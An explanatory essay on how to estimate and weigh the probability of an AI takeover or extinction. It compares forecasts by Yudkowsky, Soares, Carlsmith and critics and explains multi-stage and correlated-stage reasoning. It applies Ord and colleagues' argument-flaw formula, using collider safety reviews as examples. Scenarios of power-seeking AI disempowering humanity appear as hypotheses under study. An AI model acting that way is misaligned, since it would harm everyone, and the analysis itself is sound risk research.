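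The argument relies on an analogy with chess. An ordinary player facing Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, can be nearly certain of losing without being able to predict a single move. In the same way, people can be confident about an outcome without knowing how it will come about. This is a reply to those who say that nobody should be confident about the future because it is unpredictable.

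Chess odds can be estimated with confidence because millions of games are on record. On the standard rating scale, a 400-point gap means odds of about 10 to 1 for the stronger side, counting a draw as half a win, and an 800-point gap means 100 to 1. Chess players also have opposite goals by definition and start with equal pieces. With AI, the main dispute is whether the system would be an opponent at all. The chess analogy supports a high probability of losing to a superhuman opponent, but it doesn't help show that training will produce one.

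A board game doesn't show whether superior intelligence would win elsewhere. Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, told Soares that an AI takeover is harder to describe if it doesn't involve nanotechnology or biotechnology, though he conceded that the largest category of routes may be those nobody has thought of.

### "Most likely", 98 percent and 99.5 percent

People often attribute a single level of certainty to Yudkowsky and Soares, but their statements vary a good deal in strength.

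Yudkowsky's estimate is the most extreme. DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a New York Times profile, opens with him telling the reporter at their first meeting that there was a 99.5 percent chance that AI would kill the reporter. Those are odds of 199 to 1. Taken literally, the estimate leaves half a percent for everything that could save the reporter, including the worldwide ban Yudkowsky campaigns for. He may give a ban almost no chance, or the story may have left out the condition "if anyone builds it". *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* attributes a lower figure to him, "more than 98%", and rejects it while accepting that an AI takeover is plausible. A 98 percent chance is odds of 49 to 1, about a quarter of the odds in the profile.

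Soares was more moderate in a September 2026 essay for Zeteo, where he called the death of everyone on Earth "the most likely outcome" of building smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques. A probability of 51 percent would justify those words. He then described "at least a 10% chance" of extinction as a slightly weaker version of the same view. The difference is more than slight, because 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9 and 51 percent is about even odds.

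Soares's earlier *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* puts 85 percent on the relevant kind of AI arriving by 2070, 95 percent on safe systems being much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and 95 percent on catastrophe given both. The product is 77 percent. If the AI does arrive, the other two numbers give about 90 percent, or odds of 9 to 1. Soares said his figures seemed a bit too low to him, but they are still well below 99 percent.

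Max Harms, an alignment researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, says in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that the book argues only for the claim in its title, and he doesn't think it is about probabilities. He says nobody should read it as an instruction to believe that claim with more than 90 percent confidence, and that a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as its authors is probably making a mistake. He attributes the authors' pessimism to their many years of looking for solutions without finding any.

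That experience is evidence, but to justify moving from 95 to 99.5 percent, it has to be about 10 times more likely if the problem can't be solved in time than if it can. If the problem can't be solved, the researchers were certain to fail, so their failure is strong enough evidence only if they would have had about a 90 percent chance of finding a solution if there was one. That is a lot to expect of a small research group working mostly before the systems in question existed. If their chance of success was only 50 percent, their failure would double the odds and move 95 percent to about 97.

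### Multiplying the stages

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith reached a much lower estimate by a different method. He broke the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each one a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened. The systems he considered outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans and understand what gaining power over people would achieve.

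| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of them seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
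| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith asked readers to treat these numbers as rough. His answer ranged from about 1 to 40 percent when he tried optimistic and pessimistic values for the steps, and even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent with his mood. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that happen without one of the steps. In May 2022, about a year after publishing the report, he raised his overall figure to more than 10 percent.

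In the three-step version of his estimate, Carlsmith gives 65, 35 and 20 percent where Soares gives 85, 95 and 95. Their odds that the AI will arrive differ by a factor of about three. For what happens after it arrives, Carlsmith's numbers multiply to 7 percent and Soares's to about 90, so their odds differ by a factor of about 120. They may disagree about timing, but almost all of the gap between their overall estimates of 5 and 77 percent comes from their views of alignment and of how people would respond to trouble.

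Soares thinks the method is partly to blame. People who want to seem reasonable tend to give each uncertain step something near 50 percent. Whatever the subject, three such steps multiply to 12.5 percent and six to about 1.6 percent. Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between those values, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the number of steps. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. The standard example is a 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about even odds of surviving each of six stages on the way to the Republican nomination, and so a roughly 2 percent chance of winning it.

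Soares tested the effect on himself. He filled in all six of Carlsmith's steps, quickly and without much care, and got 69 percent, although his beliefs hadn't changed since he reached 77 percent with three steps.

Carlsmith anticipated this problem in the report, warning that it is hard to imagine fully what one would believe after the earlier steps had come true, and that people are reluctant to give any step a very high probability. But he also pointed out that condensing an argument into fewer steps can hide how much has to go wrong. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is right when a claim really does require many things to happen, as in his example from the exchange with Soares of a person who wins the lottery and is soon afterward struck by lightning while a shark is eating them.

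### A critic at 2.6 percent

In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimates the chance of disaster in five stages. He gives a 10 percent chance that people never build superintelligent agents. If they do, he gives a 70 percent chance that ordinary training makes them safe enough by default, and if it doesn't, a 70 percent chance that better methods solve the problem. If both fail, he gives a 60 percent chance that an alarming near-miss leads people to shut the systems down. If that fails too, he gives a 20 percent chance that a superintelligence couldn't defeat humanity. That leaves a chance of disaster of 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6 percent.

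According to Harms, the blogger calls a risk of this size insane and wants the world to do much more about it. He also estimates about an 8 percent chance that people will use AI to cause a comparable disaster, so his total for AI may be near 10 percent if the two figures don't overlap.

The blogger's estimate depends mostly on the two alignment stages. If someone keeps his other numbers but assumes that both ordinary training and better methods fail, the estimate rises from 2.6 to about 29 percent. His main evidence for optimism is that current chatbots seem friendly, and that training on human feedback pushes them to be friendlier. Harms replies that they only look friendly because they are too weak to do much harm. He adds that feedback from human raters teaches a system to say what the raters want to hear. If slaveholders had trained a chatbot this way, he argues, it would have learned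 to defend slavery. This is a good reason to doubt that approval and good values are the same thing, but it doesn't show how often a system trained this way would want to take over.

Bentham's Bulldog denies committing the multiple-stage fallacy, saying that he estimated each number on the assumption that the earlier protections had failed. Harms isn't satisfied with this, and objects in particular to the blogger's idea of taking an "outside view" of each stage, which means judging it by general uncertainty rather than by its details. He argues that by the fourth stage, the reader should be imagining a world in which training and the best available methods have both failed, so AI is harder to control than the blogger expected and the people in charge may be less competent than he expected. Harms also thinks the list leaves out other routes to disaster, such as a gradual loss of human influence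 or a single rogue system among many safe ones.

Stages still put a useful limit on near-certainty, because a chain of necessary steps can't be more probable than any single step in it. Someone who is 99.5 percent sure of extinction must be at least that sure that no alignment method will work in time, and that the resulting system could overcome all resistance. If five steps are necessary and equally likely, each one has to reach about 99.9 percent given the earlier ones. Even a single necessary step would have to reach 99.5 percent, so the only way to avoid the requirement for a step is to show that it isn't necessary.

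A commenter on Soares's exchange with Carlsmith questions claims that alignment is almost impossibly difficult. Those claims are about systems that nobody yet knows how to build, and the commenter doubts that anyone can be very confident about such systems in either direction.

### When stages depend on each other

Suppose a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail, and a forecaster gives each an even chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is 0.5³, or 12.5 percent.

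Now suppose the failures share a cause. Alignment is equally likely to be hard, in which case each safeguard has a 90 percent chance of failing, or easy, in which case each has a 10 percent chance. Each safeguard on its own still has a 50 percent chance of failing, but the probability that all three fail is half of 0.9³ plus half of 0.1³, or 36.5 percent, nearly three times the earlier answer. Multiplying stages gives the same result if the forecaster conditions each probability on the earlier failures. Each failure is evidence that alignment is hard, so the three probabilities rise from 50 to 82 to 89 percent. This is why Soares expects the later numbers in a chain to be high.

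Treating events as independent when they share a cause can also exaggerate the danger. Suppose three things have to go right for people to survive, each with an even chance. A forecaster who treats them as independent puts the chance of survival at 12.5 percent and the chance of catastrophe at 87.5 percent. If the three share a cause in the same way as before, the chance of catastrophe falls to 63.5 percent.

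Soares offered such an argument, in which surviving until 2070 requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If these have probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, multiplying them gives a 22.5 percent chance of survival. The numbers were illustrative, not his own estimates. His point was that an outcome tends to get a low probability when it is described as requiring several things at once. Carlsmith replied that nobody should be sure all three are needed. A mediocre research community might still solve an easy problem, for instance, and people might survive with less than 20 years of preparation.

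Harms gives an even simpler example of how to raise the estimated risk. To survive superintelligence for a century, humanity has to survive it in 2026, then in 2027, and so on. Someone who knows nothing special about 2093 might think a 99 percent chance of survival is a modest guess for that year. Multiplying a hundred such guesses gives a 37 percent chance of survival, and so a 63 percent chance that AI kills everyone. But if humanity survives the first fifty years, that should make the fifty-first look safer.

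Adding up the probabilities of separate routes can also go wrong. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes a forecaster who lists many ways for something to happen and slightly overestimates each. With 20 routes that can't occur together, estimating each at 3 percent instead of 1 raises the total from 20 percent to 60. People rarely do the sum. They just say that there are many ways for things to go wrong, and the listener assumes a high probability.

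Having many possible routes to extinction doesn't make it nearly certain if they all depend on the same uncertain condition. Ten independent methods of attack that each work 40 percent of the time give an attacker more than a 99 percent chance that at least one succeeds. But hacking, engineered diseases and nanotechnology are all threats here only if a very capable system wants to act against people. If the probability of that is 80 percent, the combined risk can't exceed 80 percent, no matter how many methods there are. Near-certainty about extinction therefore requires near-certainty about the motives that training produces, which the chess analogy doesn't justify.

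Carlsmith's remedy is to add a separate stage for whatever makes the other stages rise and fall together. In the example of the three safeguards, a forecaster would first estimate how likely it is that alignment is hard. Someone certain that it is hard would get a 73 percent chance that all three fail, because each safeguard still works one time in ten. For that chance to reach 99 percent, each safeguard would have to fail about 99.7 percent of the time.

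How a forecaster combines probabilities can affect an estimate more than new facts about AI. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* breaks the argument for catastrophe into 11 claims and gives each a probability. The writer's estimate rose over the previous year, partly because some of those probabilities had gone up. Most of the increase came from dropping a method he had used to discount his own reasoning. That method had cut his estimate by more than a factor of ten, and he now considers it completely wrong.

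## How a possible flaw in the argument changes an extreme estimate

Any argument may contain a mistake its author hasn't noticed, so it makes sense to discount an estimate for that possibility. The difficulty is choosing how much to discount it, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) gave a formula for this in *Probing the Improbable*. They wrote it for scientific reports that put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion or less, but it works equally well on arguments that put the chance at 99.9 percent.

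### The formula

Suppose scientists report a one-in-a-billion chance that an experiment will destroy the Earth. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that their argument is sound. Their number holds only if they have made no serious mistake, so they have calculated P(X given A). Someone deciding whether to allow the experiment needs P(X), the probability of the catastrophe whether or not their argument is sound.

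The catastrophe can happen with the argument sound or with the argument flawed. These two cases can't overlap, so their probabilities add up:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not-A)

By the definition of conditional probability, P(X and A) equals P(X given A) × P(A), and the same goes for not-A. Therefore:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw then contributes one in a million to the total risk, and the possibility that the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the scientists' figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, the explanation would almost certainly be a flaw in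 the argument.

The same goes for a report that calls a catastrophe impossible. That claim sets P(X given A) to zero, but the second product remains.

A mistake could also have made the scientists' estimate too high, but an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion and can rise by almost 100 percentage points. Allowing for mistakes therefore raises an estimate near zero and lowers one near 100 percent. In the middle of the scale, a small correction hardly matters. Adding 0.001 percentage points doubles a risk of 0.001 percent but raises a risk of 10 percent only to 10.001 percent.

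### Theory, model and calculation

To judge how far to trust an argument, Ord and colleagues divide it into three parts. A theory is general background knowledge, such as Newton's laws. A model applies the theory to a particular case, for example by settling which planets to include when predicting an asteroid's path. The calculation then produces a number from the model. The argument is sound only if all three parts are good enough:

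P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

The theory behind an argument only needs to be adequate for the purpose, as Newton's laws are for predicting an asteroid's path even though they aren't exactly right. If each of the argument's three parts has a 99 percent chance of being good enough, the whole argument has about a 97 percent chance.

In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the way it conducts heat to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. It is about 4.6 billion years old, more than a hundred times his highest figure. The error was in his theory, which left out radioactive decay, a source of heat inside the Earth that nobody knew about at the time. Checking his arithmetic would not have uncovered the problem.

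The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb understood the relevant theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but when the United States tested the bomb on March 1, 1954, it yielded 15. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers were expert physicists who knew the stakes were high, so skill and a strong motive to be careful don't rule out this kind of error.

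Calculation errors can be simple. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because a Lockheed Martin program used imperial units where NASA's software required metric ones. Other errors are harder to find, such as a bug in a search routine in Java's standard libraries that went unnoticed for nine years because it caused trouble only with very large lists.

### How often arguments fail

No one has measured how often risk assessments contain serious errors, so Ord and colleagues rely on indirect evidence. Journals have retracted about 1 in 16,000 of the papers in MEDLINE, a large biomedical database. A 2007 statistical analysis estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Journals usually retract a paper only when someone notices a serious flaw, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Hospital staff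 get about 1 to 2 percent of doses wrong, even though a mistake can kill. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) uses the journal figures to suggest a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance that a particle collider's safety assessment is wrong. The 1 in 10 seems too high, because a rounding error rarely reverses a conclusion, and people who calculate the risk of destroying the Earth probably check their work more carefully than most. Still, the 1 in 1,000 used in the worked example looks low.

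Elections offer a more direct test, because forecasters can compare thousands of predictions with results. Ebanks, Katz and King (2023), in *If a Statistical Model Predicts That Common Events Should Occur Only Once*, tested the standard model of US congressional elections on 10,778 contests since the 1950s, withholding the results it was predicting. For each contest, they calculated a range that the vote should fall outside only once in 10,000 times. They expected about one miss but found 61, or about one in every 177 contests.

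The standard model assumes that surprises follow a bell curve, which makes very large ones almost impossible. It also has no term for a national swing that moves every district at once. Ebanks and colleagues built a model that allows for both and found a single miss. Extreme probabilities can therefore be accurate, but telling the good model from the bad one took thousands of results.

### The Brookhaven collider

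In July 1999, *Scientific American* printed a letter about black holes at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which was about to start smashing gold nuclei together at record energies in its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that a black hole wasn't credible. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he then added that the collisions might produce particles called strangelets, "a speculative but quite respectable possibility". He thought a strangelet disaster was "not plausible". Worried press coverage followed, and later that month the laboratory's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a safety report.

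A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the two kinds that make up ordinary nuclei. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one could attract and absorb nuclei, sink to the center of the Earth and turn the planet into a ball about 100 meters in radius.

*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by the laboratory's reviewers Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, lists four conditions for a disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last, they would need a negative charge, and the collisions would have to produce them. The reviewers considered each condition unlikely. They also pointed to the Moon, where fast iron nuclei from space have struck other iron nuclei about 10²⁸ times without turning the Moon into strange matter.

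The Moon is a poor stand-in for a collider, however. A cosmic ray hits it at nearly the speed of light, so a strangelet from the collision would probably keep moving fast and break up. RHIC's beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) avoided this problem in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* by considering cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up in the gas that forms new stars and later make those stars explode. Astronomers see only a few stellar explosions per galaxy in a thousand years, which limits the chance of a dangerous strangelet to about 1 in 10¹⁹ per collision. With 20 billion collisions a year, RHIC's risk is less than 2 in a billion per year.

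Dar and colleagues concluded that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. But at the upper limit they calculated, it would make an average of one dangerous strangelet in that time, so "safely" is a poor description. Under their most pessimistic assumptions, the period fell to 5 million years, or a limit of 1 in 5 million per year. Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2004) identified mistakes in how different versions of Dar and colleagues' paper and the Brookhaven report stated the probabilities.

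Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument. If each step has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.3 percent, which is 1.5 million times the limit of 2 in a billion. A mistake in the paper wouldn't mean that the Earth was in danger. But for the overall risk to stay under the limit, the chance of disaster given a mistake would have to be below about 1 in 1.5 million, and showing that would require a separate argument.

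Physicists soon found gaps in the argument. The limit fails if strangelets live long enough to do harm on Earth but decay before they can reach a star. According to Kent's *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, the Brookhaven reviewers first claimed very large safety margins based on the Moon and other astronomical evidence. In a revised version, they conceded that strangelets with unlucky properties could invalidate all such limits, and they relied on physical theory instead.

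In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out a flaw in arguments that infer safety from the Earth's long survival. Even if planet-destroying disasters were common, everyone alive to consider the question would be on a planet that had escaped them, so the Earth's survival is weak evidence that they are rare.

For strangelets the flaw is fairly minor, because astronomers can see that other planets and very old stars still exist. It matters most for vacuum decay, another feared disaster, in which a collision shifts empty space into a lower-energy state. The destruction would spread at the speed of light, so no one could see it coming or observe that it had happened elsewhere. The reviewers had put the chance that RHIC would cause it at no more than 2 in 10³⁶, because about 10⁴⁷ comparable natural collisions had taken place close enough to affect the Earth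 by now.

Tegmark and Bostrom offered a replacement argument based on when the Earth formed, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. If catastrophes often sterilized regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. They inferred that such events strike a given place less than about once in a billion years. They also assumed that natural collisions are at least 1,000 times as likely as accelerators to trigger one, which puts the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. Over an accelerator's planned ten-year lifetime, that limit is about 5 × 10²⁴ times as high as the reviewers' figure for vacuum decay.

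Kent replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that the new argument contains a "fundamental error". If catastrophes strike at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving long enough to produce observers doesn't depend on when it formed, so the rate can't be inferred from the Earth's formation date. The inference works only for events that would also have prevented the planet from forming. Vacuum decay is such an event, so the objection is weakest where Tegmark and Bostrom most needed their argument. Kent also noted that the reviewers' most cautious assumptions support a factor of only 10 instead of 1,000, which would raise the limit to 1 in 10 billion per year.

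None of these critics found a likely way for RHIC to destroy anything. But experts had overlooked or disputed steps in every one of these calculations, and the chance of further mistakes is much greater than one in a trillion.

### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which started up in 2008, renewed concern about black holes. Johnson traces how the case for its safety changed. In 1999, physicists gave assurances that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001, two teams showed that the LHC might make one under certain assumptions about extra dimensions of space. In 2003, a CERN group responded that any black hole would quickly evaporate through Hawking radiation, which no experiment has confirmed. In 2004, a pioneer of the theory of black-hole evaporation questioned whether black holes evaporate at all.

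CERN then commissioned a new study, which Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published in 2008. They gave three arguments, and the later ones matter only if the earlier ones fail. Several physical theories predict that the black holes would evaporate. If they didn't evaporate, they should keep their electric charge, so the ones that cosmic rays make would have been stopping inside the Earth and other bodies for billions of years. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would grow too slowly to matter, or the ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

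Ord and colleagues recommend supporting an estimate with several independent arguments. If three arguments each have a 1-in-100 chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a million. The gain is smaller if the arguments share a weakness. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that a common assumption undermines all three, the chance that they all fail is at least 1 in 1,000.

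Arguments can also share a weakness in the people who make them. According to Johnson, all five members of CERN's safety group came from its own theory division. John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on a safety report, later called the reviews "a foregone conclusion", though he added that the community had a right to expect CERN to demonstrate its case. Ord and colleagues would rather have one team estimate the risk and another try to show that it is real, with each repeatedly criticizing the other's work.

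Giddings and Mangano published no probability of disaster, but in a talk Mangano gave a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ for the chance that a particular white dwarf would have survived if the LHC could make dangerous black holes. That is the probability of the evidence if the danger is real, not the probability of the danger. The figure also depends on physicists understanding white dwarfs and cosmic rays correctly, and the chance that they don't is certainly greater than 10⁻⁴⁰. According to its chief science officer, Jos Engelen, CERN went further and told its officials to call the probability of disaster zero instead of very small.

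### Confidence inside and outside an argument

In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2010) calls the two quantities in the formula the internal and external confidence levels. The internal level is the probability that follows from a particular argument or model. The external level is the probability a person should assign after allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong.

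He imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999-in-a-billion chance of winning. Modelers get confused, programmers leave in serious bugs, and people publish results with the candidates' names swapped more often than once in a billion times. Someone who knew nothing else about the race should therefore be much less confident than the model's figure implies. If the model were flawed, their estimate should move back toward the 50 percent they started with.

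A less extreme case is the 2016 US presidential election. Shortly before the vote, the Princeton Election Consortium's *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* defended a 98 to 99 percent chance that Hillary Clinton would win. It also acknowledged that probabilities above 90 percent are hard to estimate, and that a more conservative assumption would give about 95 percent. That one change makes her estimated chance of losing at least two and a half times as high. A rival site, FiveThirtyEight, gave her a 60 to 70 percent chance of winning. She lost, though one defeat can't show that 98 percent was wrong.

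The same formula applies to AI. Suppose a forecaster has an argument for a 99.9 percent chance of catastrophe, perhaps a strong version of Yudkowsky and Soares's case. She is 90 percent sure that the argument is sound, and she would put the risk at 30 percent if it failed. Her overall estimate should be 0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 93 percent. This lowers the odds of catastrophe from 999:1 to about 13:1.

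Even if the argument implied a 100 percent chance of catastrophe, her estimate would rise only from 92.9 to 93 percent. To go higher, she would have to trust the argument more or have other reasons to expect catastrophe.

| Trust in a 99.9% argument | Estimate if the fallback is 5% | If it is 30% | If it is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 71.4% | 78.9% | 93.9% |
| 90% | 90.4% | 92.9% | 97.9% |
| 99% | 99.0% | 99.2% | 99.7% |

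If the argument fails, a forecaster might fall back on the 5 percent median probability of catastrophe from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. That forecaster would need to be about 99 percent confident that the argument is sound to reach an overall estimate of 99 percent.

Confident optimists have to make the same correction. If someone is 90 percent sure of an argument that AI can't cause a catastrophe, and thinks the risk is 10 percent if the argument is wrong, their overall estimate should be 1 percent, not zero.

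### Guesses, pencils and lotteries

The weakest part of the formula is P(X given not-A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what this chance is for the LHC. Leaving out the second product amounts to guessing that the chance is zero, so it doesn't avoid the problem.

Critics can still argue that a catastrophe is very unlikely even if the safety argument is flawed, because a flaw doesn't necessarily make the danger more likely. Jaffe and colleagues say that the assumptions that would invalidate the cosmic-ray limits would not make RHIC any more likely to produce dangerous strangelets. A flaw can even remove the danger, since the LHC probably can't make microscopic black holes if the theories behind them are wrong. These are good reasons to think that the one in a thousand in the worked example may be too high for colliders. But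 they don't justify returning to the figure in a safety report unless someone can defend an extremely small probability of catastrophe when the argument is flawed.

This uncertainty is less of a problem near 100 percent, because the last term is the forecaster's estimate without the argument, and many people already have such an estimate.

Others object that the method forbids everything, even dropping a pencil, because no one can prove with complete certainty that doing so won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects dropping the pencil to a disaster, so holding on to it seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out.

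Engelen used a similar comparison to defend the LHC. He said that quantum mechanics allows a tiny chance that a pen will fall straight through a table, but that this never happens. Johnson calls this kind of argument a straw man, because the LHC's critics had a particular mechanism in mind and nobody had proposed closing it over quantum accidents that could happen anywhere. But the reply about the pencil doesn't help with a specific threat that has almost no evidence behind it, such as the one in the puzzle known as Pascal's mugging.

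Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument could be flawed. They suppose, very pessimistically, a 90 percent chance that readers should take safety reports at face value. The probability in their example then becomes 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in 10 million. That is a tenth of their earlier answer but still a hundred times the figure in the report.

People can know that a lottery ticket has a one-in-a-billion chance of winning, and the formula does not change that figure. Alexander explains that nobody has any reason to think a rigged draw would favor Bob over the other billion players. Bob's chance is therefore still about one in a billion if the argument fails, so both parts of the formula give the same answer. Collider safety is different because the low figure depends on a long argument, and the risk might be much higher if that argument fails.

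People may also misuse the method to dismiss every confident estimate. A commenter on Alexander's post, *I've got to admit I disagree with a lot of Advancing Certainty*, describes giving a probability of 0.1 percent in a disputed criminal case that he had studied in detail. Others persuaded him to back down, and he came to regret it. He thinks they objected to how confident the number was without finding anything wrong with his reasons. He says probabilities like 10 or 30 percent are for people who have read about the case for a few minutes.

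Alexander replied that he had just tested himself and got 2 out of 10 questions wrong at 96 percent confidence. A well-calibrated person would do that badly only about 6 percent of the time, so his score is some evidence of overconfidence. But a general tendency toward overconfidence doesn't show how much to discount a particular estimate. The commenter has a point that the discount should depend on the argument, including how many steps it has, whether independent critics have checked them, and how similar arguments have turned out.

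## Weighing a 1 percent chance of catastrophe against the benefits

The right decision about a 1 percent chance of catastrophe depends on what success would bring and what would be lost by stopping. People tend to ignore both by rounding the chance to something simpler. Some call the disaster unlikely and go ahead as if the chance were zero, while others feel that any chance of losing everything is too much and respond as if the disaster were certain. Rounding down does no harm when little is at stake, as when someone leaves an umbrella at home on a 1 percent chance of rain.

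### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001, CIA officials told Vice President Dick Cheney that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists in Kandahar shortly before the September 11 attacks. According to the account that journalist Ron Suskind reads from his own work in PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney replied that if there was a 1 percent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaida get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty ...".

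Cheney had a point, because a government can't wait for proof of a nuclear plot, and questioning a few scientists does little harm compared with losing a city. But treating a 1 percent chance as a certainty multiplies the expected loss by 100, so it can justify a response up to 100 times as harmful as the risk warrants. If an attack would kill 500,000 people, a 1 percent chance of it is an expected loss of 5,000 lives. A response that removes the threat is worthwhile only if it kills fewer than 5,000 people, but Cheney's rule could justify one that kills almost 500,000.

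Cass Sunstein calls the dangers that a precaution creates "substitute risks". Jeremy Waldron's 2008 review of Sunstein's *Worst-Case Scenarios* in the London Review of Books gives the invasion of Iraq as an example. Some American officials sincerely thought that Iraq might have weapons of mass destruction, and under the doctrine a small chance was enough to act on. Iraq had no such weapons, and the war killed tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqis. Substitute risks also arise in peacetime, for example when patients die of a disease while regulators are still testing the drug for it.

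Applied consistently, the doctrine can forbid every option. If stopping AI development had a 1 percent chance of leaving humanity exposed to a plague that AI could have prevented, Cheney's rule would require treating that plague as certain too.

### Expected loss and the break-even probability

About 8 billion people are alive, so a 1 percent chance of killing everyone has an expected loss of about 80 million lives, roughly the population of Germany. That figure is the average of two possible outcomes, weighted by probability. There is a 99 percent chance that nobody dies this way and a 1 percent chance that everybody does.

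Small reductions in the risk are valuable for the same reason. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains why he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He writes that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. He must mean 0.1 percentage points, because lowering a 10 percent risk by 0.1 percent of its value would save only about 800,000.

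An expected loss doesn't settle a decision until someone compares it with the expected benefit. Let B be the benefit if the technology works and L the loss if it causes a catastrophe, both measured against not proceeding. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe, the expected gain from proceeding is:

(1 − *p*) × B − *p* × L

Setting this to zero and solving for *p* gives the break-even probability:

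*p*\* = B ÷ (B + L)

Proceeding does more good than harm on average only when the risk is below *p*\*. At a risk of 1 percent, the condition becomes 0.99 × B > 0.01 × L, so the loss has to be less than 99 times the benefit. This limit matches the odds against catastrophe, which are 99 to 1.

Suppose an AI system would save 10 million lives if it worked and kill all 8 billion people if it failed. The loss is 800 times the benefit, so the break-even probability of failure is 1 in 801, or about 0.12 percent. A 1 percent risk is about eight times that. The system would have to save at least 81 million lives for a 1 percent risk to be acceptable.

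The formula is unreliable when the probability is tiny or little better than a guess, and it doesn't account for whether the people at risk have agreed to the gamble. But it shows that people who accept the same 1 percent and reach opposite decisions are assigning different values to B and L.

### Risks that repeat

It also matters whether society takes the 1 percent risk once or every year. At 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for 50 years is 0.99 to the 50th power, or about 61 percent, which leaves a 39 percent chance of catastrophe. After 69 years, catastrophe is more likely than not to have happened.

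If the danger from AI comes from a single transition to superintelligence, it may mostly disappear once that transition has gone well. If it comes instead from running powerful systems year after year, even a modest yearly risk eventually adds up to a very large one. Someone who expects AI to make each of the next 50 years better should also count all of those improvements as losses if a catastrophe happens in the first year.

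### Economic growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates how much risk faster growth would justify. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption per person by 10 percent for each year society uses it, and each year of use carries a fixed chance of extinction. Society chooses how many years to use it, and all the growth and risk from those years then arrive at once. If people survive, they keep the higher living standards forever.

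Jones starts from figures that American policymakers use, which imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1 percent chance of death is therefore as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption. Another year of AI adds 10 percent to consumption, so society should go ahead if the risk is 1 percent but stop at once if it is 2 percent, because the loss is then equivalent to 12 percent.

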